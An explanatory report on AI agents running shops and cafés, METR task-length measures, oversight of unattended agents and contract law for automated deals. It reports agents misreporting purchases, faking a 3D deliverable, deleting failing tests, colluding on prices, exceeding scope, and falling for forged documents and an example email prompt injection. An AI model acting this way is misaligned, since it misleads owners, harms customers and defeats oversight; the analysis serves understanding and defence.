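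People still delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. They also checked every purchase, since Anthropic had given Claudius no way to pay suppliers itself, and they sometimes had to intervene. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

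Petersson is more enthusiastic about the machine than Anthropic was. About a year after it opened, he said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). His claim is hard to check without the totals, and it fits poorly with his own company's estimate that a good strategy in the simulation would earn several times what any model has.

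### How reporters emptied the machine

Anthropic's employees grew tired of tricking Claudius, so the company let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try both setups in their newsroom. The agent started with $1,000. Futurism reports that it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish. One reporter gave the agents a forged company document and the minutes of an invented board meeting, in which the board suspended the CEO agent's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. The business went bankrupt after the reporters talked the agent into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

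Having a supervisor didn't help, because the reporters could deceive the supervisor too. Anthropic had added no new defenses against such tricks for the second phase.

A later Andon Labs agent, Vendo, did better against forgery. Before a conference in 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists asked it to buy things for attendees. One of them had Claude write a fake letter on hotel stationery, naming senior Fortune staff and saying a request was officially approved. Vendo rejected it. But Petersson's comments suggest that the letter was meant to obtain illegal goods, and even the first Claudius had refused orders for dangerous goods. An agent may be much less likely to refuse a colleague who asks for something legal, such as a free PlayStation.

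Vendo had more trouble with the ordinary work. It lost track of several orders among dozens of requests and recorded some items as bought when it hadn't bought them. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods barely arrived in time.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its goal was to make a profit. It chose the stock, found painters and gave them instructions by phone. It also advertised for clerks, interviewed applicants and hired two.

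People signed the lease and helped Luna with the permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Andon Labs is also the clerks' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

Luna's choices were often odd. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article based on the New York Times's reporting, reports a constant stream of candles and 1,000 paper toilet seat covers, which Luna had ordered for the staff toilet and then put on sale. It failed to schedule anyone for the opening day, and later scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. The goods had no price tags, so a customer had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna the price of a mug, which was $28.

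In August, Luna fired a clerk who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and needed a reminder before it acted (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

Nobody seems to have published audited accounts for the shop, but screens inside show its sales to the dollar. By mid-September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of the model's tokens, according to an SFGate report quoted by Slashdot. The true loss is probably larger than $40,000, with Andon Labs covering some costs separately. Five months' rent alone comes to $37,500. If Luna paid that out of the $100,000, the renovation, stock, wages and tokens together cost only $2,500 more than the shop took in, which is hard to believe when one reporter found no other customers there on a sunny afternoon.

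Luna's estimates seem optimistic. It calculated that the shop had to earn about $500 a day to break even, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The rent is about $250 a day, and one clerk at $23 an hour for eight hours costs $184. If each item costs the shop half its sale price, the shop would need about $870 in daily sales to cover just the rent and the clerk. Luna also forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely even at the time, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

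It isn't clear how much Luna decides alone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. But SFGate's reporter wrote that people still have to approve every decision. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist, though he also called Luna a decent manager and flexible about time off. Andon Labs says it monitors every interaction, so it could settle the question by publishing the logs.

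An agent called Mona runs the Stockholm café. Andon Labs gave Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. PYMNTS describes the result favourably in *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), but the only published sales figure seems to be 44,000 kronor (about $5,000), from the news tracker Distill Intelligence, which gives neither the period nor the costs. In its first week Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026) notes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the baristas put Mona's odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

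### Bargaining for 69 colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested only the buying and selling part of running a business, but with agents on both sides of every deal. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend in a marketplace on Slack. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals without checking with anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought an employee the same model of snowboard he already owned. The employees met afterward to swap the goods.

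On average, the participants thought the deals were fair, rating them about 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). They were broadly satisfied with their agents, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. However, they were volunteers at an AI company and were spending Anthropic's money, so other people might be less satisfied.

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market that involved no real goods. In two of the four markets, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

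| Measure | Result with Opus, compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About two more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with each deal, out of 7 | 0.2 points higher, which could be chance |
| Fairness of each deal | 4.05, against 4.06 with Haiku |

The median item sold for $12, so a difference of $2.50 is substantial. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

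The people who did worse mostly didn't notice. Of the 28 who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. These people had seen both sets of results, which a customer in a real market would not.

Sellers on Kasbah controlled the bargaining by choosing how fast their asking price fell. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard had no detectable effect on its prices or its chance of a sale, so the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

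### Poor judgment, too much helpfulness or missing tools?

The table lists what each agent decided and what it depended on people for.

| Case | What the agent decided | What people supplied | Did it make money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, first version | Stock, orders, prices | The starting $500 and a simulated world | The best models did on average, but not in every run |
| Project Vend, first phase | Stock, prices, discounts | Premises, payment account, wholesaling, restocking | No |
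| Project Vend, second phase | The same, plus custom merchandise | The same kinds of help, plus a check on every purchase and rescue from bad deals | In most weeks, by the end |
| Wall Street Journal newsroom | Stock and prices | $1,000 and the premises | No, it gave its stock away |
| Andon Market | Stock, prices, hiring, schedules | Lease, permits, $100,000, a credit card, a legal employer, clerks | No |
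| Stockholm café | Orders and daily operations | Lease, budget, baristas | Unknown |
| Project Deal | What to trade and at what price | The goods, $100 each, the handover | Not a business, but most owners were pleased |

The second phase of Project Vend is the closest thing to a test of why the first failed, though a rough one, because Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions over the same months. Still, some failures stopped after a particular change, while others came back in a new form.

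Missing tools explain a good part of the early losses. The first Claudius could not easily see what an item had cost, and it kept selling items for less. Most of those losses stopped once the inventory system showed the cost and Claudius had to look up prices before quoting them. Mona's eggs may be a similar case if nobody had told it what equipment the kitchen had. But missing tools don't explain the failures in Vending-Bench, where the agent could have checked its stock again at any time.

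Anthropic suspects that many of the remaining problems came from training the models to be helpful. The refunds support this, because they show Claudius and its boss, also an agent, finding other ways to give money away after discounts were against the rules. If the only problem had been a missing rule, adding one and a boss to enforce it should have stopped the giveaways.

But helpfulness can't be the whole explanation. Opus 4.6 withheld a customer's refund and colluded to fix prices in the simulation, where its instructions told it to maximize its balance and no real person was asking for a favor. Better prompts also reduced Claudius's discounts. An agent's generosity therefore seems to depend heavily on its instructions and on who is asking, and an owner who writes firmer instructions may get an agent that cheats customers.

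The remaining failures look like poor judgment. Claudius could have found the law on onion contracts by searching the web. The newsroom agents accepted a forged document as proof of who was in charge. Luna stocked a boutique with toilet seat covers. A newer model may show better judgment, as Vendo did with the hotel letter, but Vendo's false records and Luna's forgotten policy suggest that both agents still had trouble keeping track of their own work.

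Andon Market's losses are harder to blame on the agent, because a small gift shop paying $7,500 a month in rent might well lose money under any manager. Andon Labs could test this by giving a human manager another $100,000 and a similar shop nearby.

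## How long can an agent work before a person has to step in?

An agent can run for months, as Luna did in San Francisco, but that doesn't mean it can do a month's work alone. In tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the strongest models finish about half of the well-defined software tasks that would take a skilled person a full working day or more. These models still fail at most ordinary freelance projects. At OpenAI, people had to help with more than half of the longer research tasks that the company's agents completed.

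### Uptime, run length and task length

"Long-running" can describe an agent's uptime, run length or task length. Uptime is how long the agent stays available, run length is how long it works between starting and stopping, and task length is how long the same work would take a skilled person. An agent that checks an inbox every half hour for a year has an uptime of a year, but each run may last a minute and save its owner three minutes of reading. A coding agent open for an afternoon might work for 40 minutes and finish a job that would take a programmer five hours.

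Uptime is no sign of an agent's ability, since even a simple scheduler like cron can stay up for months. Run length is a poor sign, because a slow or confused agent also runs for a long time. The software engineer Addy Osmani makes similar distinctions in *Long-running Agents* (2026). He cites Anthropic's claim that a Claude Sonnet model coded for more than 30 hours in internal tests, and once produced a chat app of 11,000 lines. The 30 hours is a run length, so we can't tell from it whether a programmer would have needed a week or three months to do the same work.

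METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its best-known number, the time horizon, measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can act by itself. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go.

### How METR measures task length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. To measure this, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on each task six times, scores the results with software, and fits a curve that relates task length to the model's chance of success. The 50% time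 horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

In its simplest form, the curve is

odds of success = (H/t)ᵏ,

where t is the length of the task, H is the 50% time horizon, and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Odds of 4 mean four successes for every failure, or a success rate of 80%.

The 2025 paper estimated a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster recently, with a doubling time of four months according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May.

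These estimates are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The range was so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few failures to estimate an upper limit from. David Rein of METR said the staff were serious when they called the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Estimates for less capable models are more stable. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models after enlarging its task set in January, the new values generally fell within the old ranges.

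Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

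METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The models did worse at work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

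### Why a 50% success rate is too low

A 50% success rate is often acceptable to someone sitting at the computer, because they can check the result, discard it and try again. If the owner is away, a bad result goes unchecked, and later runs may have built on it by the time the owner sees it.

Agents reach a higher success rate only on much shorter tasks. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an article critical of such forecasts, gives the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview as four hours. If its 50% horizon is 16 hours, k in the formula is 1, and the same curve gives the other values in this table.

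| Success rate | Odds | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 4 hours |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 1 minute |

The last two rows are only a rough guide. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Ten minutes also falls within the range where Fithian found that task length is a poor predictor of difficulty. But the general pattern is still clear, and a model with a horizon of two working days may be dependable only on jobs of a few minutes.

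Agents can do better or worse than this in real work. METR's human testers were new to each task, so an experienced employee might do a "four-hour" task much faster. Few of METR's tasks penalize mistakes. METR admits this limitation, and Witkin cites it in *Against the METR graph* as one reason to distrust the measure. An agent that can email customers or spend money can do harm in many more ways before it finishes.

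### A 99% success rate, 48 times a day

Even a 99% success rate may not be enough for an agent that runs often. Suppose a timer starts an agent 48 times a day and it succeeds in 99% of its runs. If the failures are independent, meaning that one run's result has no bearing on the next, the chance of a day without a failure is

0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 0.62,

or 62%. The chance of a week without one is about 3%. For a 99% chance of a clean day, the agent could fail only about once in 4,800 runs.

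Failures often aren't independent. Suppose an agent runs every half hour and fails only because an expired password blocks every run on one day in a hundred. It still succeeds in 99% of its runs, but 99 of the hundred days have no failures and the other has 48. On that day, trying again half an hour later won't help.

METR found a similar pattern with GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which were near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50%. If failures were independent across attempts, a second attempt would raise this to 75%. Instead, the rate rises only to about 58%, because retrying doesn't help on the tasks that GPT-5 always fails.

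An average success rate can mislead an owner who uses an agent for one recurring job, since the agent may do that job almost perfectly or never get it right. Watching the agent do the job a few times is probably more informative than any general score.

### How agents do on freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 complete projects, most of them past work by freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. The agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work without help. Trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate.

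At launch, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. In the latest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Stronger models have come out since, so the best current rate is probably higher.

Some of the gain may come from a better setup. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 on a project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The limit later rose to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each agent had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticize its work. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer's fee. The real cost was lower because many projects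 stayed below the limit, but a client would also have had to pay someone to check the deliveries, since only about one in six was acceptable.

Time horizons are not a useful measure for these projects, because the models were no less successful on the projects that took people longest, and may even have done slightly better on them. The agents could not do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. METR's results therefore do not show that an agent can do any job that takes a person less than a day.

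The index also leaves out much of what makes paid work hard to automate. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that needed contact with the client, which is when a freelancer would ask what the client meant. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such self-contained tasks would not show that AI can do a whole profession.

### How long people leave agents alone

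In practice, people usually leave agents alone for much shorter periods. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In early January, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, but that cutoff had nearly doubled in three months.

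Anthropic counts the time an agent works before a person steps in as autonomous even if the user is watching. The figures cover only interactive sessions, not scheduled ones, and Claude Code's default setting at the time required the user to approve each action. New users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced approving actions in advance with watching for trouble, which requires someone to be present.

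Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked about a vague request, and in 12% it lacked a password or other access. In each of these cases, an agent on a scheduled run would have to wait for its owner or guess.

Anthropic argues that models can handle more independence than people give them, and cites METR's estimate of a nearly five-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic acknowledges that this estimate isn't directly comparable with the length of an agent's turns, since the estimate is a task length and a turn is a run length. The short turns may also show that users are right to be careful.

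Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that, in the company's own research, people intervened in over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. OpenAI therefore counts some tasks as successes even though a person helped, and fewer than half of the successes in that range would count for an agent working alone.

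Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, Naam estimates that agents can succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the agents' favor for unclear tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that forecasts based on METR's tests are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Part of that gap comes from whose working time is measured, because an expert who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster than METR's testers. If the full factor of ten applied at OpenAI, the remaining gap would be about threefold, which is still large but casts much less doubt on METR's measure.

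McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. These figures measure adoption rather than autonomy, because a firm can count as scaling agents even if its staff approve everything the agents do.

### What goes wrong when nobody is watching

Even an agent that rarely writes false notes to its memory is likely to write one over time, and that note can mislead its later runs. If it writes one in one run out of a thousand and runs 48 times a day, there is a 76% chance that its memory contains at least one after 30 days. Osmani describes a subtler version, in which an agent learns a shortcut from a few unusual cases and then applies it everywhere. The goal can also change when the harness condenses a long history to fit the model's prompt. After several rounds of summarizing,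 "find cheaper suppliers but keep the ones in Ohio" may become "find cheaper suppliers".

Instructions can also go out of date while the agent follows them perfectly. Someone might tell an agent in March to email the weekly sales figures to a colleague, who leaves in June for a competitor. The agent keeps sending the email every Monday without an error, so its log would not reveal the problem. A human assistant would probably have heard about the colleague's new job, but the agent has only the information in its files and tools.

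Prompt injection is a danger for any agent that reads text from strangers. A model receives its owner's instructions and the text of an email as one sequence of tokens. Labeling the email as untrusted, as Claude Code does with alerts, is only a partial defense, because the label is more text for the model to interpret. An attacker could send an email that looks like an invoice but includes an instruction to forward the last ten invoices to another address. If the agent saves that instruction in its notes, the attack can continue after the owner deletes the email.

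A person watching an agent may notice an odd action and stop it, but when nobody is watching, an attacker can keep trying. If a defense blocks 99% of attempts and the attacker sends 100 emails that succeed or fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Newer models resist attacks better, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in Microsoft's simulated market, but resisting one set of attacks doesn't prove that a model will resist the next. The programmer Simon Willison has warned about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these makes it much harder to steal the data.

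An agent can also exceed its authority even when no one is attacking it. A coding agent that must make all of a program's tests pass may delete the ones that fail. Osmani notes that Anthropic's instructions for one of its harnesses forbid this. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that some of their agents had gone beyond the scope people had set.

### Which remedies work?

Approval steps are common. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) by its business customers' agents, and a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. These percentages are approximate because Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls and can't see everything its customers do.

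Owners can save a lot of time by requiring approval only for actions they can't undo. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If an agent makes ten tool calls in each of 48 daily runs, approving every call at ten seconds each takes 80 minutes a day. Approving only the irreversible 0.8% would take about 40 seconds. This works only if the harness can identify those actions reliably, so listing them by type, as Anthropic does for Duet, is safer than letting the model decide each time.

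The other actions are reversible only if somebody notices the mistake in time. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file months later, but a shop may accept returns for only 30 days. Drafts and separate branches of code are safer because nothing takes effect until a person accepts it.

Spending caps limit losses without relying on the model's judgment. An agent that can spend $50 a day can't waste more than $1,500 in a 30-day month, whatever it reads or misunderstands. The cost of running the model needs a cap too, since Osmani warns that an agent can use up a week's budget in an afternoon. But a cap doesn't improve the agent's purchases or stop it from leaking a document or sending an insulting email.

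The evidence on using separate programs to check agents' work is mixed. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own work and that adding a critic improved the results, though it did not report by how much. It also built an automated judge to replace the human evaluators. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but accepted too many projects. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3% for people. Of the projects the judge accepted, at most about 35% of GPT-5.5's and 44% of Opus 4.8's were good enough for a client.

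One of GPT-5.5's deliveries shows why. The job was to produce realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude model and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file, and current AI models are poor at using 3D software. A checker that shares the worker's weaknesses will miss many of its mistakes, as Seymour Cash did in Anthropic's office shop.

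Ordinary code is better at catching simple faults. Scale Labs found that 35.7% of failed projects were incomplete, 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files, and 45.6% failed because the work looked amateurish. A short program can check that a file opens or that a video lasts a full minute, but it can't do much to detect amateurish work. METR uses both programs and people to look for runs in which a model may have cheated, and several human reviewers then decide how to score them.

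### How often should someone check?

An owner can estimate how often to check from the cost of checking and the cost of leaving a mistake in place. Suppose a review costs c dollars of the owner's time, the agent makes a lasting mistake r times a day, and each mistake costs d dollars a day until someone finds it. If the owner checks every T days, a mistake goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average. The total daily cost is

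c/T + rdT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2c/rd).

If a review costs $10, the agent makes a lasting mistake every ten days, and each mistake costs $20 a day, the owner should check about every three days. If each mistake costs a hundred times as much, $2,000 a day, the owner should check only ten times as often, about every seven and a half hours.

The formula assumes that a review finds every mistake and that damage builds up steadily. But paying a thief or leaking a customer list does most of its damage at once, so the owner has to approve actions that risk such damage before the agent takes them, however well it has done so far.

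## Who is responsible for what an unattended agent does?

If an agent places an order while its owner is asleep, the owner usually has to honor it. Lawyers settled this before language models existed, because people have long made contracts through vending machines and automatic ordering systems. They have not settled who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing, or whether a shop has to admit agents.

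### Contracts with nobody present

A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance, which raises the question of how an owner can agree to one while asleep. Lord Denning addressed a similar question in a 1971 English case about a car park, reasoning that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in. The owner shows intention by setting up the machine, so they don't have to know about each customer.

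US law takes the same approach in the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that every state except New York has adopted in some form. It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person's review. Both a cron job and a language-model agent fit this definition. Under section 14, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person, or with another electronic agent "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the terms they reached.

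Section 14 rules out the argument that there was no contract because no person intended one at that moment. Ordinary contract law still applies, so not every such deal is valid. Section 9 attributes the order to the agent's user. The drafters' comments give the example of a computer programmed to order goods when stock reaches a certain level, and they treat its purchase order as the act of the person who uses the computer.

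The comments call an electronic agent a tool, which is not what lawyers usually mean by an agent. A human agent who buys something without authority may have to compensate the seller. Software has no money and no legal personality, so anyone seeking compensation must pursue its owner or one of the companies involved. The drafters foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

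The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and meant it to cover AI and deals between machines, according to the UN Information Service (2024). It applies to systems that operate "in a deterministic or non-deterministic manner", so it clearly includes language models. The General Assembly passed a resolution on the Model Law that December without a vote, but a model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it. More than a hundred jurisdictions have enacted laws based on UNCITRAL's older texts on electronic commerce. It isn't clear whether any has enacted this one.

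### When the order is a mistake

Section 10 of the US act protects people who make a mistake while dealing with a machine. Suppose a woman orders 1,000 mugs from a website when she wanted 100. She can cancel if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, and if she tells the seller promptly, returns the mugs and hasn't benefited from them. If the site showed her a confirmation screen, she had that chance and can't use this rule.

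The rule covers only errors that a person makes. If her agent orders the 1,000 mugs, that is a system error under the drafters' comments. The general law of mistake applies unless she and the seller had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors.

That law often doesn't help a disappointed buyer. In an English case from 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats, believing they were old. The judges held that a buyer's mistake about quality doesn't cancel the sale, even if the seller noticed it and kept quiet. An agent that buys a child's play tent for four adults has made much the same mistake. If the listing was accurate, the owner would probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy. US courts can be more generous when the seller had reason to know of the mistake, which might help somebody whose agent orders 1,000 mugs for a small apartment.

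### Selling at 250 times the market price

The leading case on a mistake between two programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades itself, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which then stopped placing orders. A warning message that would have revealed the problem had been switched off.

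Over the next six days the order book emptied. Around midnight on 19 April, Quoine's software wrongly calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and it bought ether for them with bitcoin at the best price available. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, but almost the only offers left came from a trading firm called B2C2, whose program priced ether at 10 bitcoin whenever it had too few other prices to work from.

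The programs made 13 trades, in which B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract by four judges to one. The majority held that the programs had formed valid contracts even though nobody knew about them at the time. Quoine argued that its customers had made a mistake about the price. Under Singapore law, such a mistake can undo a contract if the other side knew about it, or should have known and behaved unconscionably. But a program doesn't know anything in the legal sense, and B2C2's staff had not seen the trades.

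The majority therefore asked whether the programmer, when he wrote the program, knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of this. They also considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who wrote most of the program, had added the price of 10 mainly so that the software would keep running when the order book was empty, and to protect the firm if a trade did occur. He thought such a trade unlikely. The judges accepted that he had not been trying to exploit another party's mistake.

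They also found that the customers' mistake was about the circumstances of the contract, when it needed to be about the terms. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought anyone who saw the trades would have known something had broken. Boonen emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, a summary of the case, Mance thought a court could cancel a contract if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen a fundamental error, no matter when the error arose.

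### What if no programmer foresaw the action?

The majority limited their test to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. B2C2's program quoted a price of 10 bitcoin because Boonen had typed that number. A language model usually generates its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses.

The test works when a person can foresee the program's action, but people use language models largely for situations they have not foreseen. Removing randomness doesn't solve this. A developer can make a model more or less deterministic by having it always choose the most probable token, and still have no idea what it will do with a particular email.

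Suppose someone tells an agent to buy camping gear cheaply for resale. One night a shop lists its $400 tents at $4. The model writes in its transcript that the price is probably an error, then orders 50. The company that trained the model did not anticipate this purchase, and the owner is asleep. If a court considered only what the programmer or the owner knew, the shop might have to deliver $20,000 worth of tents for $200. Buyers who knowingly placed the same order themselves would probably lose in court. In an earlier Singapore case, people knowingly ordered laser printers at a mistaken price, and the court ruled that the seller did not have to deliver them.

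A court could instead focus on whoever wrote the standing instruction. It would then hold an owner responsible for telling the agent to look for pricing errors. It might also hold an owner responsible for reading the transcript before the sale went through and doing nothing, since the Singapore majority considered what the person running a program learns later. The owner who slept through everything would still not be held responsible.

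The law could also treat an owner as knowing what is in the agent's transcript, much as it often treats employers as knowing what their employees learn at work. However, a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of why it acted, and owners could avoid the rule by not keeping transcripts.

Mance's approach seems more workable because it doesn't depend on how the software reached its decision. Any reasonable person would see the error in a $4 tent or a $23.7 million book about flies. Similarly, under UNCITRAL's Model Law, a party can't rely on something the other side's system did if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew or should have known this. Both rules make contracts less certain, which was the Singapore majority's main worry. The traders had agreed to let programs deal for them and had not reserved a right to review the results. Anyone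 who loses money on an automated trade also has a reason to claim afterward that the price was obviously wrong, and that claim is much harder to judge at 1.3 times the market price than at 250 times.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

An agent can't make a contract with a shop that keeps it out. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and has an optional shopping assistant. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products off the site. Amazon could have blocked the assistant's visits if Perplexity had labeled them as coming from an agent, but Perplexity chose not to.

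Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She ordered the company to stop and to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

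On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit canceled the order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The order had been on hold during the appeal and never took full effect. Amazon had argued that Perplexity's assistant acts autonomously on directions from Perplexity's servers, so its visits are Perplexity's. Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. The judges admitted that no earlier case was a close match, but concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. They reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" gains access, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

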